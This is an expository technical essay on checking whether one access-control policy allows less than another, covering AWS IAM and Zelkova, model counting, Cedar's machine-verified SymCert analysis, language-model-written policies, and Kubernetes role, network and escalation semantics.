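Suppose Carlos's identity policy lets him read and save files in a log bucket in his AWS account, and the bucket's policy also lets him save files. If an administrator removes the save permission from the identity policy, the new version allows strictly less than the old one, but Carlos can still save files. Within a single account, an allow from one of the two policies is enough if the other doesn't explicitly deny the request (AWS, *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account*).

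A more dangerous case arises when someone removes an explicit denial that seems to have no effect. Suppose the bucket policy lets Carlos delete files:

| Carlos's identity policy | What the document allows on its own | What Carlos can do |
|---|---|---|
| Old: allow reading, deny deletion | Reading | Read |
| New: allow reading | Reading | Read and delete |

The two versions of the identity policy allow the same requests, so comparing them on their own shows that they are equivalent. But the old version blocked the permission in the bucket policy, and the new one does not. A policy can therefore allow no more than another on its own, yet result in more access when combined with other policies.

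A stricter comparison avoids this problem by requiring the new document to allow only requests that the old one allowed, and to explicitly deny every request that the old one explicitly denied. Each request then keeps its outcome or moves towards denial, so under the evaluation rules above the edit cannot add access, whatever the other policies contain. The edit can still leave access unchanged, so proving that it reduces access requires evaluating the other policies too.

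Those other policies must be the same on both sides of the comparison. Carlos's effective access may grow if an administrator narrows his identity policy while a colleague lifts an organization-wide limit. The comparison must then be between all the policies before the changes and all the policies after them. In case C, the administrator of account 111 can give another role access to the Photo bucket without any change to the bucket policy. The bucket's owner would have to monitor account 111's policies or name particular roles in the bucket policy.

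Amazon uses IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer to check changes to its own service control policies before they take effect. A change must not permit access that should never be allowed (the upper limit), and it must preserve the permissions that applications need (the lower limit). Barnett and colleagues report that the tool answered 99% of a random sample of one million requests within 349 milliseconds.

### Counting the requests that a policy allows

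Model counting can measure how much access a change adds, because it counts all the solutions of a formula. An ordinary solver stops at the first solution, so it can show that a change adds access but not whether it adds one request or a billion.

For example, suppose a system has four users, five actions and ten files, which makes 200 possible requests. Policy B lets all four users read all ten files, so it allows 40 requests. Policy A lets one user, Ana, perform all five actions on four of the files, so it allows 20. A allows half as many requests as B, but B does not contain it:

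| Requests | Number |
|---|---|
| Allowed by both (Ana reading four files) | 4 |
| Allowed only by A | 16 |
| Allowed only by B | 36 |

If A allows strictly less than B, it has the smaller count, but a smaller count doesn't prove that A allows strictly less. B contains A exactly when no request satisfies "A and not B". Vatsa and colleagues describe using the number of requests that satisfy this formula, together with the number that satisfy "B and not A", to measure how far apart two policies are.

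File names can in principle be any length, so a counting tool needs a maximum length to avoid infinite totals. A count of zero then proves containment only for names up to that length. Counts also don't reflect how important each request is. Permission to read any file whose name is three lower-case letters adds 17,576 requests, even if no such files exist, while permission to delete the payroll database may add only one.

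### Why Zelkova counts addresses

Size is the right criterion for one AWS check, which decides whether a policy makes a resource public. S3 and other services use Zelkova for this check. Roughly, a policy is public if it grants access beyond a limited set of trusted entities, such as particular accounts or networks. Size works well as a criterion for account numbers, because a policy can name only a tiny fraction of the trillion possible ones.

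A policy that names a large block of network addresses may still be private, because a single company may own a block of 16.8 million IPv4 addresses (2²⁴). But IPv4 has only 256 blocks of that size, and a policy could list them all. AWS therefore chose a numerical limit after talking to customers, which D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) describe in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies*. Zelkova first sets aside the parts of a policy that name other trusted entities, and the policy is public if the rest allows requests from more than 2²⁴ addresses.

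Standard SMT solvers cannot count solutions, so Zelkova first groups addresses that the policy treats alike. In one of the paper's examples, a policy allows Alice from addresses beginning with 14 or 15, allows Bob from addresses beginning with 20 or 21, and denies everyone from addresses beginning with 14. (User names do not count as trusted entities here, because AWS does not assign them.) This gives three groups:

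| Addresses beginning with | Size of the group | Can anyone get access? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16.8 million | No |
| 15 | 16.8 million | Yes, Alice |
| 20 or 21 | 33.6 million | Yes, Bob |

The solver has to test only one address from each group. The permitted groups add up to 50.3 million addresses, so the policy is public.

The team tested two ways of writing this as a formula on 700,000 policies that mention IP addresses. The better one gave an answer within three seconds for all but seven of them. The count of addresses is exact because there are finitely many addresses and every address in a group gets the same treatment.

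### Policies written by language models

Eiers's group has used solver comparisons and counting to test whether language models can write and explain policies. Besides the loose descriptions discussed earlier, Vatsa and colleagues gave GPT-4 lists of specific requests to allow or deny. There were 100 lists, each with 35 to 180 requests. Every policy GPT-4 wrote was syntactically valid, but on average the policies treated only 83.82% of the listed requests correctly. Even a perfect score would not have established containment, because the score covers only the listed requests.

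The group also rewrote its 47 loose descriptions in a structured notation, with lines such as "ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/". GPT-4 then wrote more precise policies in most cases, but someone who can write these lines has already done much of the work of writing the policy.

A later study by the group, *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, removed the human description. A model explained each of 587 AWS policies in words and then, in a new conversation, wrote a policy from that explanation. The researchers checked whether the two policies were equivalent. They also gave the model 20 requests, half of which the original policy allowed, and asked it to predict whether the policy would allow each one.

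| | Result |
|---|---|
| Equivalent policies, models without step-by-step reasoning | 15.4–45.8% |
| Equivalent policies, most reasoning models | 86.4–93.7% |
| Equivalent policies, the weakest reasoning model (a version of Claude) | 36.0% |
| Correct predictions about requests, reasoning models | 59.1–67.9% |

Guessing would give 50% on the last task. The best model, Grok 3, reproduced 93.7% of the policies but predicted only 67.9% of the requests correctly, possibly because an explanation can restate a policy rule by rule, so a model can rebuild the policy without working out how its rules interact. Grok 3 dates from early 2025, so current models would probably do better.

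A solver can check a language model's policy against a specification that is precise but incomplete. An administrator can write down an upper limit and a few permissions that the task requires, let a model write the policy, and have the solver check it against both. The study leaves out this case when it concludes that using language models to write policies is paradoxical, because existing tools can compile a complete, unambiguous specification without a language model, and an ambiguous one provides nothing definite to check the model's policy against.

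### Describing the difference between two policies

The same study's tool, PolicySummarizer, uses a language model for a narrower task. It first translates a policy, or the difference between two policies, into a finite automaton that accepts exactly the resource names in question. It then converts the automaton into a regular expression, which is correct but often unreadable. In one example, the expression had more than 4,000 characters, although the policy only allowed the .mp3 files in one folder and the .txt files in another.

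A language model then writes a shorter expression. PolicySummarizer counts the names that both expressions match and divides by the number that at least one of them matches. A result of 1 means the two expressions match exactly the same names up to the maximum length. If the result falls below the user's threshold, the tool discards the shorter expression and returns the longer one.

The test used 546 pairs, each an AWS policy and an altered version of it. The altered version allowed more in 302 pairs, less in 48, and the same in 126. Another 44 pairs were incomparable, and the solver ran out of time on 26. For access that the alteration had removed, 88 of 91 short descriptions were exact. For access that it had added, 298 of 340 were exact, but 25 had almost no overlap with the real difference. The model was therefore less reliable at describing added access, which a reviewer checking for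 containment needs to see. A threshold on the description's score is meant to catch such failures. The study recommends setting it to 1 for high-security reviews, because a description that scores 0.99 could still omit an important file.

In a user study, 41 people compared two policies that looked different but were equivalent. Working from the policy text, 18 correctly answered that the change added no access, and 16 that it removed none. With PolicySummarizer, 39 and 38 did. Everyone worked from the text first, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the same policies twice, although the researchers calculate that this is unlikely to explain most of it. They acknowledge that a plain equivalence check would also have settled this task. The study shows how badly people compare policies by eye, but it provides little evidence of how well the summaries explain a real difference.

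### Summaries without a language model

IAM Access Analyzer produces its summaries with a solver alone. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, illustrate the method with a policy of three statements:

1. Allow requests from the networks vpc-a and vpc-b.
2. Allow requests from the organization o-2.
3. Deny requests from vpc-b unless they come from the organization o-1.

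The method collects the values that appear in the policy and adds "anything else" for each field. This gives three kinds of network and three kinds of organization, so there are nine combinations, and the policy allows five of them. Listing all five would be correct but longer than necessary, so the analyser starts with the broadest description, "any network and any organization", and uses Zelkova to check whether the policy allows any request that fits it but none of the narrower descriptions. If so, it reports the description as a finding. Otherwise it moves on to the narrower ones. The result is three findings: access from vpc-a, access from o-2, and access from vpc-b together with o-1.

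The findings cover every request that the policy allows, so a user who considers every finding safe can consider the policy safe. The findings may also cover requests that the policy denies. For example, "Access from o-2" includes requests from o-2 through vpc-b, which the third statement blocks.

For this reason, comparing findings cannot replace comparing policies. Suppose someone changes the third statement to deny requests from vpc-b unless they come from o-1 or o-2. The policy now allows requests from o-2 through vpc-b, but the method produces the same three findings as before. A direct check for requests that the new policy allows and the old one does not would find the added access.

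A finding can include more access than the policy allows, but the full set of findings never omits access that the policy allows. A description from PolicySummarizer can include too much or omit allowed access unless the threshold is 1. PolicySummarizer can also describe the difference between two policies, but so far it reports only which resources are affected. Findings can also specify users, networks and organizations. In a test on 165 of the more complicated policies in use at AWS, the analyser took less than 430 milliseconds per finding for all but one policy.

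Access Analyzer originally summarised resource policies one at a time. In June 2025, AWS (2025) added findings that combine the effects of identity policies, resource policies and both kinds of organization-wide limit. They list every user and role in an organization that can reach selected storage buckets and databases. The analyser checks these resources once a day, so someone may be able to use access granted by mistake before the analyser reports it.

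## Cedar: a comparison proved correct

Zelkova had to work with an existing policy language, and its incomplete encoding can cause false alarms. AWS designed a newer language, Cedar, without features that would have prevented an exact comparison. Developers use Cedar to write access rules for their own applications, such as who may open a shared photo, and Cedar's engine decides each request. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) present the language as the first authorization language with a sound, complete and decidable translation for solvers. Torlak's SymCert later added machine-checked proofs for the whole comparison, including the step that produces counterexamples.

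### Policies, entities and schemas

Every Cedar policy either permits or forbids something. It can limit the principal, the action and the resource, and may add further conditions. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy matches it and no forbid policy does, regardless of their order. Torlak uses the example of LearnEd, an invented online learning platform. This policy lets every user take introductory computer science courses:

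```
permit (principal, action == Action::"take", resource in Category::"CS")
when { resource.level == "100" };
```

Users, courses and categories are entities, which are named objects with attributes such as a course's level. Entities form a hierarchy. A course can belong to several categories, and a category can belong to other categories, but never to itself, even indirectly. The condition `resource in Category::"CS"` is true if the category CS is anywhere above the course.

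A schema declares the types of entity, their attributes and the possible actions. It therefore fixes the dimensions along which requests can vary:

| LearnEd's schema | What can vary |
|---|---|
| Users can take courses | Which user and which course |
| A user may have a premium plan | Whether the user has one, and its name |
| Every course has a level | The level, which can be any text |
| Courses and categories can belong to categories | Which categories are above the course |

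An application can also send Cedar a record called `context`, which holds details declared in the schema, such as the time or the sender's IP address. A policy that mentions an undeclared attribute fails Cedar's type check. So does a policy that reads an optional attribute, such as the premium plan, without first testing whether it exists. A Cedar version of the faulty message-queue policy would therefore have to state explicitly that it accepts messages without a source. Invented actions like s3:FooBar can't cause false alarms, because the schema lists every action.

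Stored data, such as a course's categories, count as part of the request here. A comparison of two policy sets covers every collection of users, courses and categories that fits the schema.

### Keeping the comparison decidable

A type of question is decidable if some procedure answers every instance of it correctly in a finite time. Several restrictions keep comparisons of Cedar policies decidable:

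- Policies have no general loops and no side effects, so each one becomes a finite formula.
- Whole numbers have 64 bits, so the solver can treat them as bit patterns of fixed length.
- Each Cedar type corresponds to exactly one solver type. To make this possible, Cedar does not let a record with an extra field pass as a record of the shorter type.
- The formula constrains the hierarchy only for a finite set of entities.

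### From policies to a formula

Torlak wrote SymCert in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs, as Isabelle does. SymCert's symbolic compiler translates each policy into a formula. It uses variables for the user and the course, and functions for the stored data. The solver may choose the values of these functions freely, as long as the same input always gives the same output. If anc(x) is the set of all entities above x, the LearnEd policy becomes:

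P = (CS ∈ anc(resource)) ∧ (level(resource) = "100")

SymCert's authorizer then combines these formulas in the same way as for AWS policies, but it also has to account for errors. A Cedar policy can fail with an error, for instance when a sum is too large for 64 bits, and Cedar then treats the policy as not matching.

Suppose a shop rewrites its rule for purchases:

- **Old version:** permit a purchase when price + fee ≤ 1,000.
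- **New version:** permit every purchase, but forbid it when price + fee > 1,000.

In ordinary arithmetic, the two versions are equivalent. But if the price is 2⁶³ − 1 and the fee is 1, the addition fails. In the old version, the permit policy then doesn't match, so Cedar denies the purchase. In the new version, the forbid policy doesn't match, so Cedar allows it. The old version therefore allows strictly less than the new one.

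SymCert's formulas include "error" as a possible result of each expression, so the solver can find this purchase. Torlak reports that error handling was one source of subtle bugs during development, and that the proofs caught them.

### Ruling out impossible hierarchies

The formula P does not prevent the solver from choosing an impossible hierarchy. Cutler and colleagues give the example of a condition that requires team A to be in team B and team B to be in team A. No valid hierarchy satisfies it, but an unconstrained solver can put each team in the other and raise a false alarm.

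The obvious solution, adding two general rules, makes the problem undecidable because the rules apply to infinitely many possible entities. The first rule is that no entity is above itself, and the second is that anything above an entity's ancestor is also above the entity. With these rules included, the solver may time out or return "unknown".

SymCert's hierarchy enforcer applies the rules only to entities that the policies can reach, which it calls their footprint. According to Cedar's documentation, the footprint consists of expressions in the policies that can refer to an entity, such as `resource`, a named category, or an attribute whose value is an entity. For the LearnEd policy, two constraints are enough:

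- CS ∉ anc(CS)
- If CS ∈ anc(resource), then anc(CS) ⊆ anc(resource)

Every valid hierarchy satisfies these constraints, so they cannot hide a real violation.

### Extracting a finite counterexample

Torlak demonstrates the whole process by checking whether the LearnEd policy denies every request. The solver looks for a request that satisfies P and the two constraints. It finds one for a course called "Lean 101", with level 100, in the categories CS and All.

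This is not yet valid data. The solver's functions give ancestors to every possible category, and here they make All an ancestor of every category, including itself. The constraints didn't prevent this cycle because All is outside the footprint.

SymCert's counterexample extractor first repairs the hierarchy. It keeps the ancestors that the solver assigned to entities in the footprint and leaves every other entity with none. After this repair, All is no longer its own ancestor. P is still true because it depends only on entities in the footprint.

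The extractor then collects the entities that occur in the policies, the request and the solver's functions. There are finitely many, because the solver describes each function as a finite table with a default value for all other inputs. The result is a valid request that the policy allows, in which Alice wants to take Lean 101. That course belongs to CS, which belongs to All.

The proof of completeness needs the extractor because completeness requires a valid counterexample whenever the formula is satisfiable. Cutler and colleagues had reported a proof on paper that the encoding was sound and complete. Torlak points out that their work proved only the symbolic compiler correct and had no way to turn the solver's answer into valid, finite data.

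### Proving the translation correct

For the compiler to be correct, its formula must give the same result as Cedar whenever someone fills in the values of a real request. Torlak divides the proof into two equalities:

formula with the values filled in = translation of the policy with the values already filled in = Cedar's result

Suppose a condition requires a course's level to be "100", but the course's level is "200". The first equality guarantees that translating the condition and then inserting "200" gives the same result as inserting "200" first and then translating. Here, that result is "false". The second equality guarantees that Cedar's evaluator also returns "false".

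Given both equalities, the Lean proof that the compiler is correct takes four lines. An earlier attempt to prove this in one piece, in the verification language Dafny, reached about 8,000 lines for only part of Cedar and was hard to maintain.

### Adding a forbid policy

LearnEd's second policy stops users without a premium plan from taking premium courses:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"take", resource in Category::"Premium")
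when { !(principal has premiumPlan) };
```

Its formula is F = (Premium ∈ anc(resource)) ∧ ¬hasPlan(principal). Let B be the set with only the permit policy, and A the set with both policies. B's formula is P, and A's is P ∧ ¬F. The two questions become:

- **"A and not B"** is P ∧ ¬F ∧ ¬P. This is a contradiction, so B contains A.
- **"B and not A"** is P ∧ ¬(P ∧ ¬F), which simplifies to P ∧ F. A user without a premium plan satisfies it by requesting a level-100 course that belongs to both CS and Premium.

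A is therefore strictly weaker than B, though the forbid policy may not currently block anyone. If LearnEd has no premium introductory course in computer science, A and B give the same access until someone adds one.

Because the analysis covers all possible data, it can also produce counterexamples that a developer considers irrelevant. Suppose that in LearnEd's current data, CS belongs to a larger category called Science. The old policy permits courses in Science and the new one permits courses in CS, so the new policy allows nothing extra. But the schema does not require CS to belong to Science, so the solver finds a hierarchy in which it doesn't and reports a violation. The completeness theorem guarantees only that the counterexample fits the schema.

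### Two calls and four answers

SymCert checks containment with verifyImplies(C₁, C₂, ε), where C₁ and C₂ are policy sets and ε represents all the requests and stored data that fit one combination of principal type, action and resource type. The check succeeds if C₂ allows everything in ε that C₁ allows.

Cedar's documentation gives two theorems for this check. If the solver's formula is unsatisfiable, C₂ allows every well-formed input that C₁ allows. If it is satisfiable, C₁ allows some well-formed input that C₂ denies. "Well-formed" means that every entity referred to exists and the hierarchy has no cycles.

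Two calls are enough to produce the four answers of Cedar Analysis, the open-source tool that AWS released in 2025:

| verifyImplies(new, old) | verifyImplies(old, new) | The new set is |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | Equivalent |
| Holds | Fails | Less permissive |
| Fails | Holds | More permissive |
| Fails | Fails | Incomparable |

In Cedar, a "less permissive" result proves that one policy allows strictly less than another, because a counterexample exists whenever a check fails. One PASS and one FAIL from AWS's CheckNoNewAccess can't prove this, since the FAIL may be a false alarm.

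Each answer covers only one combination of principal type, action and resource type. Cutler and colleagues describe a to-do list application with two policies. A permit policy lets all users create lists and see which lists they own, and a forbid policy stops interns from creating lists. A single permit policy that excludes interns then replaces both. The new set is equivalent to the old one for creating lists, but less permissive for seeing one's own lists, because interns can no longer do so. The new set as a whole allows strictly less than the old one if it is less permissive for at least one combination and either equivalent or less permissive for every other.

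Cedar (2025) shows developers how to run such checks in a loop over every combination. In version 4.11.1 of Cedar's command-line tool, each run covers only one combination, so a complete comparison may need several runs. The tool also leaves out any access that depends on policy templates, which have blanks for the principal or resource that an application fills in later. It prints a warning when it ignores templates.

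Containment is also unhelpful for comparing two forbid policies on their own, because neither allows anything and so they are always equivalent. Cedar has a separate check for whether one policy matches every request that another matches. A developer can use it to confirm that a new forbid policy blocks at least as much as the old one.

### Effort, speed and findings

Torlak verified five analyses from a service at AWS. They check whether a policy set denies everything, whether it allows everything, whether one set contains another, whether two sets are equivalent, and whether two sets allow no requests in common. Modelling all five took 39 lines and less than an hour, and proving them correct took 512 lines and seven hours.

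That one working day depended on 663 hours of earlier work on SymCert. The framework has 2,239 lines of model and 21,747 lines of proof, nearly ten times as many.

A demonstration tool then analysed all eight example applications that Cedar's developers had published. It ran 1,527 queries in about 23 seconds on a four-core computer with 16 GB of memory. In every application, the median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 milliseconds to solve. Each application had between 2 and 15 policies, so these times are weak evidence of how long queries would take on much larger sets.

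The tool reported two kinds of issue, unintended shadowing and redundancy, across the DocumentCloud, SalesOrgs and TinyTodo applications. In Cedar Analysis, a permit policy is shadowed if another permit policy already allows all its requests. (In a firewall, a shadowed rule has the opposite action to the rule that shadows it.) A shadowed permit policy grants no extra access, but it can mislead an administrator into deleting it to revoke access. The deletion would change nothing, and comparing the policy sets before and after would show that they are equivalent.

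### What the proof assumes

SymCert's solver component, 566 lines of the model, has no correctness proof, so the theorems hold only if it is correct. A decidable question can still take a long time to answer. Cedar's command-line tool sets a 60-second limit when the user specifies which copy of the solver to run.

The theorems also assume that applications supply well-formed data. Suppose set A permits every course, and set B has two policies, one permitting courses with level "100" and one permitting courses with any other level. On well-formed data, A and B are equivalent. But if an application asks about a course without supplying its record, both of B's policies fail with an error, so B denies the request while A allows it. Torlak notes that nearly every interesting property would not hold if such incomplete data were allowed.

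The schema must also match the application. If the schema lists only the actions "take" and "preview", a policy that permits those two by name is equivalent to one that permits every action. Once a developer adds a "delete" action, only the second policy permits that action. A comparison is therefore valid only for the schema it used, and developers need to repeat it when the schema changes.

The proofs apply to the Lean model, but the service runs a version in Rust, a faster language. Developers test the two against each other every day on randomly generated inputs. Similar tests of Cedar's engine had found nearly two dozen bugs by 2024. This is good evidence that such tests find errors, but it doesn't prove that the Rust version has none.

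### The cost of adding dates and times

Cedar originally had no type for dates. In *Datetime Extension*, GitHub users apg and khieta (2024) proposed one with separate fields for the year, month, day and so on. Torlak replied that policies using it would be impossible to analyse. Cedar lets policies put values into sets, and requiring every date in a set to be valid would bring back the "for every" rules that make the problem undecidable. Even without sets, each date would need conditions for month lengths and leap years, which would slow the solver down.

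The accepted version, Cedar's *datetime extension* (2024), stores a date as the number of milliseconds since the start of 1970, so comparing dates only requires comparing whole numbers. Suppose policy A lets a user view a photo for 7 days after its creation and policy B for 30 days. For A to allow a request that B denies, the photo's age would have to be at most 604,800,000 milliseconds and also more than 2,592,000,000, which is impossible.

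Dates in validated policies must be fixed text, such as `datetime("2026-12-05")`. Ordinary code converts this text into a number before the solver starts, because a formula for converting arbitrary text would be too complicated.

Torlak compares the work needed for this extension with that for two others:

| New feature | Cedar's formal definition | SymCert |
|---|---|---|
| Entity types with a fixed list of members | 107 lines, 3 days | 22 lines, a few minutes |
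| Dates and durations | 950 lines, 26 days | 2,537 lines, 8 days |
| Tags on entities | 367 lines, 1 day | 1,261 lines, 4 days |

The first feature took little work because SymCert could reuse its support for actions, which already come from a fixed list. Dates and durations added 15 new functions, and each needed its own proofs. The developer who added them to SymCert was new to Lean.

The design also limits what policies can express. Cedar can't work out the day of the week from a date, so an application has to supply the day as a separate value. The solver treats the two values as independent. Suppose A permits access on 5 December 2026, a Saturday, and B permits access on every Saturday and Sunday. B permits every real request that A permits, but the solver can report a violation in which the date is 5 December 2026 and the day is Wednesday.

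### Why totals must come from outside

Cedar has no function for the current time. According to the datetime proposal, such a function depends on changing state and "cannot be modeled in SMT". Even `currentTime() == currentTime()` could be false if the clock advanced between the two calls. The application therefore supplies the time with each request. For example, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for AI agents, provides it as `context.system.now` (AWS, *時間型政策支援*, "time-based policy support").

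For the same reason, the application must keep any running total, such as the amount someone has spent today, and pass it in as, say, `context.spent`. Evaluating a Cedar policy has no side effects, so a policy cannot add a payment to a total and store the result for the next request.

Cedar can compare spending limits when the application reports the total spent so far. Suppose A permits a payment when spent + amount ≤ €50, and B permits it when spent + amount ≤ €100. A allows strictly less than B, since B permits everything A does and also permits a €10 payment by someone who has already spent €60. The proof covers every total the application might report, but it can't establish that the reported total is correct. If the application never updates the total from zero, A allows any number of €50 payments. Comparing policies over whole sequences of payments would also require a model of how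 each payment changes the total, which Cedar leaves to the application.

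## Kubernetes: permissions, ports, quotas and deadlines in separate objects

Kubernetes spreads the rules for a single program over several configuration objects, which different people may maintain, whereas a Cedar policy set holds all of an application's access rules in one place. Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs containers (programs packaged with the files they need) on a group of machines called a cluster. It starts containers in small groups called pods. Administrators divide a cluster into namespaces, for example one for each team.

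| Object | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Role, ClusterRole | Actions on the Kubernetes API, such as reading a setting or starting a pod |
| RoleBinding, ClusterRoleBinding | Which users and programs have a role |
| NetworkPolicy | Connections to and from pods |
| Pod, Job | CPU, memory, running time and credentials |
| LimitRange, ResourceQuota | Defaults and totals for a whole namespace |

A checker has to combine the separate objects that set permissions, ports, quotas and deadlines to find out whether one program can do less than another. Kubernetes itself checks containment only for roles.

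### The built-in check on roles

A role is a list of rules, each of which allows certain verbs (such as "get" or "create") on certain types of object. A rule can also name individual objects. There are no deny rules, so a user's permissions are the union of the rules in all the user's roles.

Without a safeguard, anyone who could edit roles could give themselves every permission. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* (RBAC stands for role-based access control), users can therefore create or change a role only if they already have every permission in it, in the same namespace or across the cluster. However, users with the `escalate` permission can put anything into a role. The same restriction applies to giving a role to someone, except for users with the `bind` permission.

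The comparison has three steps:

1. A function called ConfirmNoEscalation, which pkg.go.dev lists among Kubernetes' Go packages, collects the rules that apply to the user.
2. BreakdownRule splits every rule of the new role into small rules. According to *package validation* (2025), each has at most one verb, one resource and one resource name.
3. Covers looks for a single rule of the user's that covers each small rule. If it finds none for some of them, the check fails and returns a list of those rules.

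Suppose Ana has one rule that lets her get pods and services, and another that lets her list pods. She tries to create a role for getting and listing pods. Neither of her rules covers both permissions, so a test that compares whole rules would wrongly reject the role. Kubernetes splits the new rule into "get pods" and "list pods", finds that her first rule covers one and her second covers the other, and accepts the role. If she adds "list services", Kubernetes rejects the role and can report that permission as the reason.

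The check also handles wildcards correctly. A rule with `*` as its verb allows all current and future verbs, so Covers accepts it only if the user also has a rule with `*`. Listing every verb that exists today is not enough. To see why this works in general, take a small rule with `*` in some fields and a request that uses a brand-new name in each of those fields. Only a user's rule that also has `*` in all of those fields can allow this request, and that rule covers the whole small rule. The check is therefore sound and complete for the verb, API group, object type and object name, assuming that any name could come into use. A rule that names no objects counts as having `*` in the object name field, because an empty list of names means every object.

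Comparing Kubernetes' role-based rules covers only permissions. *KubeFence* (2025) points out that these rules apply regardless of the contents of the objects that users submit. For example, the same permission covers creating a pod with a tight memory limit and creating one with no limit.

The check also runs only when someone creates or changes a role or binding. If an administrator later takes a permission away from Ana, any role she created with that permission still contains it. She may also create a role identical to her own, so the check shows that a new role allows no more than hers, but not that it allows strictly less.

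### Two workloads compared

Suppose a company runs a nightly reporting job, B, and a developer proposes a replacement, A, with smaller numbers almost everywhere. Both read settings through the Kubernetes API and send results to outside servers. The last column gives Kubernetes' default for a missing value:

| Field | B (reference) | A (new) | If the field is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings it may read | "prices", "rates" | "prices" | Every setting in the namespace |
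| Destinations | 203.0.113.0/24 (256 addresses) | 203.0.113.16/28 (16 addresses) | Every destination |
| Ports | TCP 443 | Missing | Every port |
| CPU limit | 2 cores | 1 core | Whatever the machine has free, unless the namespace sets a default |
| Memory limit | 4 GiB | 1 GiB | The same as for CPU |
| Running time | 30 minutes | Missing | No deadline |
| Credential lifetime | 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |

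A looks narrower. A checker that goes through the objects one by one and compares only the fields that both versions contain would approve it. Filling in the defaults changes the result:

| Object | Only shared fields | With defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Role | A is strictly weaker | A is strictly weaker |
| NetworkPolicy | A is strictly weaker | Incomparable |
| Job (CPU, memory, time) | A is strictly weaker | Incomparable |
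| Credential | A is strictly weaker | A is strictly weaker |
| All together | A is strictly weaker | Incomparable |

One counterexample is a connection to 203.0.113.20 on port 22. Only A allows it, because Kubernetes treats a network rule that lists no ports as matching every port. In the other direction, only B can read "rates".

A's Role allows strictly less than B's, but A has no deadline, so it can still read "prices" 45 minutes after it starts, when Kubernetes would already have stopped B. A's credential lasts only ten minutes, less than B's, but Kubernetes gives a running pod a fresh credential before the old one expires, so A can go on using the API indefinitely. The ten-minute limit mainly restricts how long a stolen credential would work.

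A missing limit is the most permissive setting, as with tokens, but a missing object can mean either almost no access or unrestricted access. A service account, the identity a program uses to call the API, has almost no permissions until someone gives it a role, whereas a pod can open connections to anywhere until a NetworkPolicy applies to it. A NetworkPolicy that restricts outgoing traffic allows no outgoing connections if its list of outgoing rules is empty, but allows all of them if the list contains one empty rule.

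CPU and memory limits apply to each container, so ten copies of A could use ten cores. A ResourceQuota can cap the total for the namespace, and if it covers CPU limits, Kubernetes rejects any pod that has none. A pod specified without a CPU limit may run without one, get the namespace's default or be rejected. Comparing two workloads doesn't show whether either fits under the quota, because that depends on what else is running.

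### Why the objects have to be compared together

Suppose the developer fixes A by adding port 443 and a 20-minute deadline. Every object in A is now narrower than its counterpart in B, even with defaults included, but that still doesn't prove containment.

A NetworkPolicy selects pods by their labels, which are short tags such as `app: report`. If the developer also changes the pod's label to `app: reports`, the policy no longer selects it, and unless another policy does, the pod can connect to any address on any port. Checking each object separately misses this, because the policy's text is no broader than before and a label is not a permission.

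To catch this, the checker has to work out which policies apply to each pod. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* gives the rules. If E₁, E₂ and so on are the sets of outgoing connections that the selecting policies allow, then for a pod p:

- out(p) = every connection, if no policy that restricts outgoing traffic selects p
- out(p) = E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ …, otherwise

Incoming connections follow the same pattern. A connection from pod p to pod q goes through only if it belongs to both out(p) and in(q). A solver can compare two such formulas the same way it compares two firewall lists.

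Because of the first line of the definition, adding a first policy to a pod can only remove access, while adding a second can only add it. Deleting one of two policies never adds access, but deleting the last one opens everything. Counting policies, or checking that a change only adds or only deletes them, therefore doesn't show whether the change allows more or less access.

A joint check can also remove false alarms. If A's policy adds a connection to a database pod, comparing the two NetworkPolicies reports new access. But the connection still fails if the database's own policy does not admit A.

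Small differences in the text can also change what a rule allows. Kubernetes' documentation shows a rule that admits pods with the label "client" in Alice's namespaces. With an extra hyphen before the second condition, a pod has to meet only one of the two conditions, so the rule admits every pod in Alice's namespaces and every client pod in the local namespace.

### Permissions that lead to others

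So far, the comparison has covered what a program may do now. Several Kubernetes permissions also let their holder obtain more:

- **Creating pods:** the user can choose any service account in the namespace for the new pod, and the program inside then has that account's permissions.
- **Binding roles:** a user with `bind` can hand out roles that contain permissions the user lacks.
- **Impersonation:** a user with the verb `impersonate` can send requests as someone else.
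- **Access to a machine's proxy:** Kubernetes warns that this allows commands to run in every pod on the machine, and that it bypasses the audit log.

One example in Kubernetes' documentation lets the user user-1 create role bindings in one namespace and bind the roles "admin", "edit" and "view". The example is meant to let user-1 grant those roles to other people, but the same rules let user-1 become an administrator of the namespace with one request, by creating a binding that names user-1 as the recipient. A comparison of direct permissions would miss this.

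Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied the general problem in 1976. They modelled a system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and a set of rights in each cell. Commands change the table, so one command might let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it. Looking up a cell shows what is allowed now, but working out what could become allowed means considering every table that some sequence of commands could produce.

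They proved that no algorithm answers the second question correctly for every set of commands. The proof constructs commands that imitate any computer program step by step, using the table as memory, and that grant a particular right only if the program stops. An algorithm that could always predict whether someone obtains the right could also predict whether any program stops, which Turing had shown to be impossible. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) uses the result to distinguish a fixed state of permissions from the harder question of which rights someone could acquire through permitted changes.

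The theorem does not rule out answers for particular systems. If no command can create new users or objects, there are only finitely many possible tables, and a program could in principle search them all. For Kubernetes, a checker can hold the list of accounts and roles constant and start with the permissions of one account. It then adds the permissions of every account the first can impersonate or run pods as, adds every role it can bind, and repeats until nothing changes. This process always ends, but it can miss permissions gained through kinds of steps the checker doesn't include.

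Parisel applies a similar idea to AI agents. Two agents can be linked if one can write something that the other reads or they can communicate directly. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes the actions of every agent it can reach through sufficiently high-impact links. Parisel presents this as a measure of exposure and does not claim that every such path gives one agent control over another.

### When containment carries over

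Suppose B has every direct permission that A has. B can also obtain everything that A can obtain if three conditions hold:

1. Both start in the same surroundings, with the same accounts, roles and other programs.
2. Having an extra permission never makes a step unavailable.
3. A step has the same effect whoever takes it.

Under these conditions, B can copy any sequence of steps that A takes, because after each step B still has at least A's permissions.

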